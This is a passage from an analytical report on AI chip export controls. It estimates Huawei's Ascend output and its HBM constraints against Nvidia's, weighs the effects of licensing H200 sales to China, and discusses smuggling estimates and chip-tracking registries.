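Starting from free trade, adding only the logic control reduces China's output by 700,000 chips, and adding only the HBM control reduces it by 940,000. These losses sum to 1.64 million chips, more than China ever made. Starting with both controls in force, lifting only the HBM control adds 240,000 chips, and lifting only the logic control adds none. These gains sum to 240,000 chips, although the two controls together reduce output by 940,000. An estimate of one control's effect therefore means little unless it is clear which other controls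 stay in place.

### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI treats memory as the limit on Huawei's chip production, so it estimates how many chips each source of memory can support. In the table, an Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e and a 910C as about 0.76.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
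| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e, and the small difference comes from rounding. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with nearly seven times the compute, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. That share would be 6% at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year.

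Chinese HBM is enough for only 240,000 of those chips. Epoch gets that number by following CXMT's wafers through production. The table below approximates the calculation, assuming 18 usable stacks per wafer, based on the 25% yield discussed earlier, and that 80% of packages work.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A year of HBM wafers at CXMT's end-of-2026 rate | 30,000 × 12 | 360,000 |
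| Wafers that reach finished chips in 2026 | ÷ 4 | 90,000 |
| Usable stacks | × 18 | 1.62 million |
| Huawei's share | × 75% | 1.22 million |
| With stacks from XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | + 0.16 million | 1.38 million |
| Stacks in working packages | × 80% | 1.10 million |
| Ascend 950DTs | ÷ 4 | 275,000 |
| H100e | × 0.5 | about 140,000 |

This is about 15% above Epoch's figure. The second step, which matters most, is Epoch's adjustment for CXMT's late expansion and long production time. Because of these delays, most of the capacity added in 2026 produces nothing until 2027. In the fifth step, Epoch assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. The seventh step assumes the smaller version of the 950DT, with four stacks.

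The HBM3E yield that Popa reports for CXMT fits the 25% assumption, but the late start of production makes the assumed timing doubtful. If no Chinese HBM reaches Huawei's chips this year, the total would fall by 240,000 chips (120,000 H100e), or about 14%, which would hardly change the comparison with Nvidia.

The foreign stockpile may already be nearly gone. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). If around 610,000 of those were 2025 chips, as the stockpile calculation assumes, Huawei sold nearly 300,000 of this year's 430,000 chips in the first quarter.

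### Why other forecasts gave lower numbers

Forecasts for 2026 differ by a factor of more than six. The lowest came from Patel and colleagues, who predicted in September 2025 that Ascend output would fall from 805,000 that year to 250,000–300,000 in 2026. The same month, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips. The Council on Foreign Relations published a median case and an aggressive one in December 2025, and AI Frontiers published its estimate in February 2026. The last column uses the same conversion rates as before.

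| Forecast | Chips in 2026 | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | 190,000–230,000 |
| RCR Wireless | 600,000 | Huawei's plan for 910Cs alone | 460,000 |
| AI Frontiers | about 600,000 | Chips with Chinese HBM | 460,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 1 million | Half 910Cs, half 950s | 630,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive | 2 million | Half 910Cs, half 950s | 1.3 million |
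| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All Ascends | 880,000 |

Epoch's estimate is closer to that of Patel and colleagues than their totals suggest. Both expect Chinese HBM to support roughly 250,000 chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks each, before packaging losses. Epoch expects about half as many stacks to end up in working chips, but Huawei's newer chip needs only four.

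The rest of the difference comes from sources of memory that the earlier forecast left out. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling and expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while in Epoch's model it lasts into 2026. They also dismissed chips with slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei made these chips half of its production.

The prediction of a fall was wrong about the total number of chips but nearly right about chips with fast memory. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, mainly because Huawei has accepted slower memory in the 950PR. Without the 750,000 950PRs, the 2026 total is 750,000, slightly below the 2025 figure.

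The AI Frontiers figure starts from 7 million HBM "dies," which must be stacks. At eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield, 7 million stacks would be enough for 612,500 chips, while 7 million single dies, at eight per stack, would be enough for only about 77,000. Seven million stacks is several times what CXMT now seems likely to deliver in 2026.

The Council's estimates start from a lower base. Its median for 2025 is 400,000 chips, and it calls 800,000 aggressive, but Epoch and Patel and colleagues both put that year's output at about 800,000. The Council's figure may be lower partly because it confused two years. It attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025, which closely resembles Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026.

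Despite this, the forecasts all put Nvidia far ahead of Huawei. The lowest puts Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e, and the highest puts it at less than 6%.

### From scarce memory to weak chips

Stockpiles and smuggling may not last, so Epoch also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Huawei's output rises to about 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's, which rises to nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much as Huawei. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% over the period because other Chinese chip designers are also expanding.

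Epoch splits this gap into two factors that multiply together:

$$\frac{\text{Nvidia's compute}}{\text{Huawei's compute}} = \frac{\text{Nvidia's usable HBM}}{\text{Huawei's usable HBM}} \times \frac{\text{Nvidia's compute per GB}}{\text{Huawei's compute per GB}}$$

How much usable HBM each company has depends on how many wafers its suppliers use for HBM and how much of the resulting memory works in finished chips. The compute per gigabyte of HBM depends on the logic dies.

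| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Share of the total gap due to HBM supply | 81% | 52% |

The last row, which is not Epoch's, splits the gap using logarithms, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add. By this measure, HBM supply accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 but only half in 2028. Most of the rest comes from SMIC's older process, and therefore from the controls on lithography machines and TSMC's wafers.

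In Epoch's model, HBM still limits how many chips Huawei can make in 2028, so halving its HBM that year would halve its output.

The 9× figure is also less certain than the others because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its future chips. Epoch assumes 256 GB for Rubin Ultra, the main Nvidia chip in Epoch's 2028 forecast. Nvidia originally planned about 1 TB, but is reportedly considering as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce. If Nvidia settled on 512 GB, the same HBM would supply half as many of its chips, so its compute per gigabyte would be only about 4.5 times Huawei's and the total gap would shrink to about 50×.

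Huawei also sped up its plans in September, raising its target for the performance gain over two generations of Ascend chips from fourfold to sevenfold (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Much of the extra gain comes from doing arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, which many AI models tolerate well. H100e is based on 8-bit arithmetic, so it would not include any gain that applies only to 4-bit numbers. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

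### Smuggling and the 2030 scenario

If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, an amount Epoch calls implausible. The 80,000 chips that Epoch attributes to smuggled HBM in 2026 need only about $140 million of memory at that price, allowing for packaging losses, so smuggling would have to grow nearly 300-fold in two years.

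Even the 2026 figure is a rough guess. Epoch looks for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM, converts the excess to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes Huawei gets 80% of it. If the smugglers charge several times the normal price, as Reuters' sources say, the same revenue would represent much less memory. But this method also misses any smuggling by other companies.

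For 2030, Epoch assumes a scenario in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times China's HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e if its chips keep doubling in performance each generation and it can get enough logic dies. This is 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output two years earlier, in 2028. The scenario is much rougher than the forecasts to 2028, partly because Huawei has not published specifications for the chip used in the scenario.

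### If only the HBM ban were lifted

If the United States had lifted only the HBM ban at the start of 2026, Huawei could have put HBM in all its 950s. The next limit would probably have been SMIC's wafer output.

Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That seems too high. Those chips need 10 million good logic dies, which would take about 60,000 wafers a month at 14 good dies per wafer. This is all of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026, and three times the capacity that Nikkei's report implies for the whole of China. To make that many dies from 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need a yield above 50% on these very large dies.

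The table below uses the smaller 950 and the lower estimate of capacity, just under 20,000 wafers a month. It keeps the yields used earlier for SMIC and leaves the number of Huawei 910Cs at 430,000, assuming those chips use leftover TSMC dies.

| | Ban in force | Ban lifted, 10,000 wafers a month for 950s | Ban lifted, 20,000 wafers a month for 950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950s | 1.07 million | 2.25 million | 4.5 million |
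| Total H100e | 880,000 | 1.5 million | 2.6 million |
| HBM stacks for the 950s | 1.7 million | 12 million | 24 million |
| Packaging wafers a month | 10,400 | 19,000 | 34,000 |

The middle column is more realistic, because SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve Huawei's rivals. In that column, the ban deprives China of about 600,000 H100e in 2026. The right-hand column gives an upper limit of about 1.7 million if SMIC has only 20,000 wafers a month. The limit would be higher if SMIC had more capacity or better yields.

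Packaging could limit China before it reaches the figures in the right-hand column. To reach them, Chinese packagers would have to more than triple the capacity they use for Ascends, and TSMC needed about a year to more than double its own. Data centres probably would not be the limit. At the power consumption of Huawei's Horinger site, described below, an extra 600,000 H100e would need about 1.3 gigawatts (GW), and 1.7 million would need 3.6 GW. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data centres in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States.

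Getting the HBM would be the larger problem. If Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have eight stacks each, and Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM, as Epoch assumes, the world makes about 90 million stacks. Huawei would need 13% of them in the middle column and 27% in the right-hand one. Chinese buyers got 13 million stacks in 2024, but only because Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers. In late 2026 Huawei would have to outbid Nvidia. If memory also limits Nvidia's production, Nvidia would lose about 2.7 H100e for each one Huawei gained this way.

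In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography tools, Patel and colleagues report. Beijing seems to have agreed that logic was no longer the main limit, though it may also have left out requests it expected Washington to refuse.

If the United States lifted only the restrictions on TSMC, Huawei would have no more HBM than before, so it couldn't make more chips with fast memory. But TSMC's newer processes could perhaps double the compute of each one, which would add 160,000 H100e across 320,000 950DTs. Huawei could also order more chips that use slower memory. Lifting the HBM controls too would give Huawei better chips and many more of them, and the gain would be much larger than the two separate gains combined.

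### Lost imports are probably larger

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6–5.8 million H100e, at least five times what Huawei will make this year. Even at half that share, the lost imports would be several times larger than the production lost to the HBM ban.

This is a gross figure, before subtracting the licensed and smuggled chips that China did get. It may also be too high because Chinese firms might not have kept their old share of such a fast-growing market. An Nvidia B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e, so at Epoch's price of roughly $40,000 per B300, 4.6 million H100e would cost $74 billion. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones. The Council thinks this is mainly because Chinese firms can't get the chips. If that is right,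 many of them would spend more if chips were available.

Part of China's compute loss results from Beijing's own choices. The Council notes that Beijing has refused to let in some American chips that Washington would allow, such as Nvidia's H20. Chinese suppliers are under pressure to cover up to 80% of domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An American control doesn't reduce China's compute if Beijing would have blocked the import anyway.

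Chinese companies make up for some of the remaining lost compute by renting. American rules let them use Nvidia chips they can't own through cloud providers abroad. Patel and colleagues say ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud in the United States and can rent Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google. Malaysia has become a large market for Nvidia partly because of demand from Chinese renters.

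The amount of compute Chinese firms rent is hard to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme to find out how China uses compute. Renting only 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output would give Chinese firms as much compute as all of Huawei's production. However, Beijing restricts sending large amounts of Chinese data abroad, so rented chips are more useful for training models than for serving Chinese users. The United States can also cut off access to rented chips at any time, but not to chips already in China.

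### What H100-equivalents leave out

Epoch converts a chip to H100e by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. For the 910C, which doesn't support the 8-bit format, it uses 16-bit arithmetic instead. The result is a theoretical maximum, and real performance also depends on other factors.

Software is probably the most important factor. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, below the 76% that its specifications suggest. At 60%, the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch's 2026 estimate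 would be worth about 70,000 fewer H100e than at 76%.

The software has improved since then. According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 910Cs in June (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an already trained model and usually takes much less compute than training one from scratch, so this doesn't settle whether Ascend chips can handle the largest training runs. Software can also improve quickly. On one Nvidia system, changing only the program that serves the model raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 words or word fragments per second per chip.

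H100e also ignores memory speed, so a 950PR and a 950DT count the same even though the 950DT reads memory two and a half times as fast. H100e therefore understates the effect of the HBM ban. In the middle column of the last table, lifting the ban raises the compute of Huawei's chips by 70% and their total memory bandwidth about 2.7-fold. Huawei also trails Nvidia by less in bandwidth than in compute. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% as much in 2028.

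Nvidia connects 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans to connect 8,192, but at that scale distant chips have to share links and may slow each other down. The larger system suits models that spread their work across many chips and exchange very small messages. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well it handles other work.

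A count of H100e also leaves out price. Epoch guessed that a 950DT would cost $20,000. At that price, a B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and has the same memory bandwidth per dollar. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for the card that carries the 950DT. At that higher price, the B300 does more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and has nearly twice the memory bandwidth per dollar.

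### Horinger and Colossus 2

Data centres offer a partial check on these production estimates. In November Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each roof and worked out how much computing equipment the units could cool. Four buildings had enough cooling for powerful AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts (MW). Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that three of the four were running.

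They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were at the site, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. This gave 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100e (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Because the mix of chips is inferred from the sales estimates, the site is not a fully independent test of them. The result is at least plausible, since the site's 910Cs would be about 11% of all those Huawei had sold by March.

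Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as the Chinese site at Horinger. A search for other large Chinese sites found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The size of the largest site matters as well as national output, because a company that wants to train a very large model usually wants its chips in one place. However, Chinese firms could have put their chips in fewer sites, so the 14-fold difference partly reflects how they chose to distribute them.

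Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's three working buildings at 170 MW and $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open this month and a fifth, with newer Ascend 950 chips, in early 2028. Horinger would then have the computing power of about 141,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

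## Selling H200 chips to China while supply is short

In January 2026 the United States began licensing sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024 that does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. At the time, American buyers couldn't get all the AI chips they wanted. A sale to China could therefore leave American users with less computing capacity, as well as adding to China's.

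### What the rule allows

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia and AMD could sell some chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licence review for chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and "total processing performance" below 21,000. This score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 scores 36,000 and stays barred.

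The seller has to certify, among other things, that

- the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips
- making the chips won't take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- China will get no more than half as much processing power from that model as American customers have received since its launch
- the buyer has no military role and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
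- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from the shipment in the United States.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must enter the United States for testing, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when they arrive. The policy covers only buyers inside China. By default, BIS still refuses to license sales to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

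In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates how many H200s China could buy under the 50% cap. If Nvidia had sold 2.1 million H200s and 75% were in the United States, China could buy 787,500. IFP allows for up to 1 million, which it says would provide four times as much compute as the chips China could make in 2026. By Epoch AI's newer estimate, 1 million H200s would provide only slightly more compute than Huawei's output alone.

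### Ordered, licensed and delivered

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January. By May the US had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But Kessler told Congress in July that very few of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

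By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese officials told companies that month that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese chips for running models. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of their licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

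| | H200s |
|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies by January | more than 2 million |
| Allowed by the 50% cap, on IFP's estimate | 787,500 to 1 million |
| Licensed by Washington | up to 100,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent; other buyers' limits unclear |
| Total Beijing might accept, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Delivered to the mainland by early November | about 10,000 each for several companies |

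On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have moved chips there before recording a sale, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may be wrong.

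Two days later, a BIS rule on remote access took effect. The rule requires sellers to get a licence to supply any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It will make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, but the law firm doesn't list the H200 licensing policy among the changes.

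### How many B200s an H200 displaces

IFP bases its calculation on memory. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, each eight dies high, and a B200 has eight stacks of the same kind. If memory makers can't produce any more of them, 100,000 extra H200s use the stacks for

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{6}{8} = 75{,}000\ \text{B200s}$$

A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. For each unit of compute that China gains, American users therefore lose

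$$\frac{0.75 \times 4{,}500}{1{,}979} \approx 1.7\ \text{units}$$

The loss is larger than the gain because a B200 does more arithmetic with each stack of memory. IFP finds an even larger loss of about 2.6 units if the memory would otherwise have gone into Microsoft's Maia 200.

The 1.7 depends on several assumptions:

- Memory makers can't increase their output at all. IFP says this makes its figures maximums.
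- Memory is what limits B200 production, so there are enough logic dies and packaging slots for the extra B200s.
- All the displaced B200s would have gone to American users.
- The H200s are newly made and don't come from existing stock.
- Peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is a fair measure of what each chip is worth.

The second assumption is doubtful for late 2026, when logic wafers seem to be the binding stage, though only narrowly. An H200 has one large logic die and a B200 has two of similar size, made on closely related TSMC processes. If dies are the limit, an extra H200 displaces half a B200, and the loss falls to about 1.1 units. As for the third assumption, IFP itself estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If the displaced B200s would have been distributed the same way, American users would lose about 1.3 units, even if memory is the limit.

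The fourth matters because Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Exporting those chips takes no memory or wafers from anyone. It hurts American buyers only if one of them would have paid the Chinese price, and IFP finds the public evidence of such demand weak. Combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. However, the typical rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so some companies might have wanted to buy at the right price.

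Nvidia made another 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, before pausing production to wait for a decision from Beijing. On IFP's assumptions, making them left American users with about 187,500 fewer B200s. If those H200s are among the chips in Hong Kong, neither the United States nor China is using their compute.

### If supply can grow

Higher demand can also lead suppliers to make more. Let *s* be the share of the H200s' inputs that comes from extra production, with the rest taken from other buyers. For a small increase in demand,

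$$s = \frac{\varepsilon_S}{\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_D}$$

where ε_S is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%, and ε_D is the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases. If output rises by 0.2% and other purchases fall by 0.6%, *s* is 25%. The American loss is then the earlier figure multiplied by (1 − *s*).

| Share from extra production | B200s delayed per 100,000 H200s, if memory is the limit | Units lost per unit China gains, if memory is the limit | Units lost per unit China gains, if logic dies are the limit |
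|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 56,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 37,500 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 19,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With memory as the limit, the United States loses more than China gains unless extra production covers at least 41% of the stacks.

Most of the evidence suggests that *s* was low in 2026. All three HBM makers had sold their 2026 output in advance, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. New HBM fabs at SK Hynix and Micron won't reach mass production before 2027. Samsung planned to expand its HBM capacity by almost 50% by the end of 2026, but IFP estimates that the added capacity is only about 10% of the world total, and most of it is for HBM4, which the H200 doesn't use. For logic chips, some TSMC customers reportedly offered double the normal price for wafers.

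Nvidia also made this trade-off itself when it paused H200 production in March and moved the TSMC capacity to Rubin chips. Rubin uses a different generation of memory, HBM4, so the move is better evidence that the two chips compete for wafers and packaging than that they compete for finished memory stacks.

Supply wasn't completely fixed, though. Nvidia was expected to cut production of some gaming chips by 30–40% to free memory for AI chips, so some of the memory for an extra H200 may come from gaming chips rather than other AI chips. Amkor was packaging most of the H200s for China, which reduced demand on TSMC's own lines somewhat. A value of *s* between 0 and 25% seems reasonable for 2026, which gives a loss of roughly 0.9 to 1.7 units. By 2028, as the new fabs start production, *s* should be much higher.

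The ratio is a poor measure of the two countries' relative positions. If Nvidia made 1 million new H200s for China and IFP's assumptions all held, the United States would lose about 1.7 million H100e, or 7% of what Nvidia makes in 2026. China would gain 1 million H100e, more than Huawei makes in the same year. China would gain just as much if supply were fully elastic and American users lost nothing. The main argument against the sales is therefore that they would ease China's own shortage, and the diversion of supply from American users is an additional argument.

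### The case for selling

Supporters expect the sales to pay for American research, keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software, and take customers from Huawei. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a BIS press release that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued in April that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

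The $2.4 billion was small for a company of Nvidia's size, about 2% of the $108 billion it had forecast for the quarter without counting on any sales of data-centre processors to China. Revenue in the previous quarter was more than double that of a year earlier. A shortage also weakens the argument for making new H200s. If memory limits production, each $27,000 H200 takes the place of three-quarters of a B200, so it brings in more revenue only if a B200 sells for less than $36,000. Epoch AI puts the price of the somewhat better B300 at about $40,000. By contrast, selling 700,000 H200s from old stock at $27,000 each would bring in about $19 billion.

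Huawei already can't fill its orders, whereas the argument about it depends on a shortage of customers. Prices for Nvidia chips also show how much demand is unmet. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result that listed H200s at 437,350 yuan each (about $65,000), more than twice the reported licensed price. A few hundred thousand H200s might reduce the prices Huawei can charge, and so the money it has for expansion, but would hardly reduce the number of chips it sells this year.

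This could change towards the end of the decade, if Huawei can make enough chips to need more customers. Before the rule came out, the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The cap allows at most a third of that number, but even that many would give China a large and immediate gain in return for an uncertain effect on Huawei years later.

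The strongest argument for selling H200s to China is that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. Huawei's software has caused the most trouble in training, and engineers who train models on Nvidia chips keep writing code for them. But Chinese developers can stay on Nvidia's software without H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, H200s would add little to this dependence.

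The H200 was supposed to keep China dependent, and Beijing limited imports for that reason, much as Clayton and colleagues' model predicts. As early as January, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was rejecting the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations thought that Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20, a much weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones. Beijing's response to the H200 makes that less likely, though it could still be holding out for Blackwell chips.

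### Why a licence works as fast as a ban

A ban on finished chips reduces a country's compute from the first shipment it stops. The HBM ban took more than a year to bind fully, and tool controls are slower still. Relaxing a ban on finished chips works just as fast, because the buyer needs only servers, a building and electricity, and doesn't have to build a fab or improve its yields. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. They also contain 3.6 million stacks of HBM3E, which China couldn't legally buy separately. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to use roughly 1 million Chinese-made stacks this year.

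Washington has already approved those chips for export, so whether they reach the mainland now depends mainly on Beijing. The United States can refuse the next licence application, but it can't easily take back chips it has already allowed out. The chips also stay useful for years. Nvidia said in February that much of cloud companies' capacity on its six-year-old Ampere chips was sold out, so an H200 delivered in 2026 could still be in use in the early 2030s.

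## Tracking finished chips

A licence or a ban applies when a chip is sold. After that, an exporter often has only the buyer's word for where the chips went, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls don't themselves provide a way to check. Tracking is meant to fill this gap. It adds nothing to what the rules already deny China, but it can reduce the number of chips that get through despite them, so its value depends on how many would get through without it.

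### How many chips smugglers move

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China shortly before members of Congress proposed a tracking law in May 2025, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He later acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

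The known cases give a rough minimum, but prosecutors and journalists usually report them in dollars. The table converts the dollars to chips at two prices from late 2026: $65,000 (from a listing in China) and $27,000 (the reported price of a licensed H200).

| Case | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling ring that federal prosecutors uncovered | over $160 million | 2,500–5,900 |
| Financial Times investigation, July 2025 | $1 billion | 15,000–37,000 |
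| Charges against three people, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | 38,000–93,000 |
| All three | about $3.7 billion | 56,000–136,000 |

The first value comes from the investor site Parameter, the second from a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, and the third from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report. The total could be too high, because the cases may overlap, the charges are allegations, and the $2.5 billion includes whole servers. It could also be too low, because it leaves out undetected shipments.

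Ownership records give a very loose upper limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, a figure that would include lawful purchases. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued.

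It seems plausible that between 50,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled over the past few years, but these data can't rule out more than a million. The 600,000 licensed H200s reported in Hong Kong in November are at least four times the number of chips in known smuggling cases. A licensing decision can therefore matter more than a large improvement in enforcement.

### Registries and inspections

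The simplest form of tracking is a registry, in which each chip has a serial number and its owner reports where it is and who buys it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute compares this to the way Amazon tracks packages, in a remark that Tom's Hardware quotes from the Financial Times. The comparison is a little generous, because a registry relies on reports from owners who may have something to hide. Still, if a registered chip turns up in China, investigators can use its serial number to identify the last owner who reported having it.

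Inspectors can check whether the reports are true. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and they check n at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

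$$1-(1-f)^n$$

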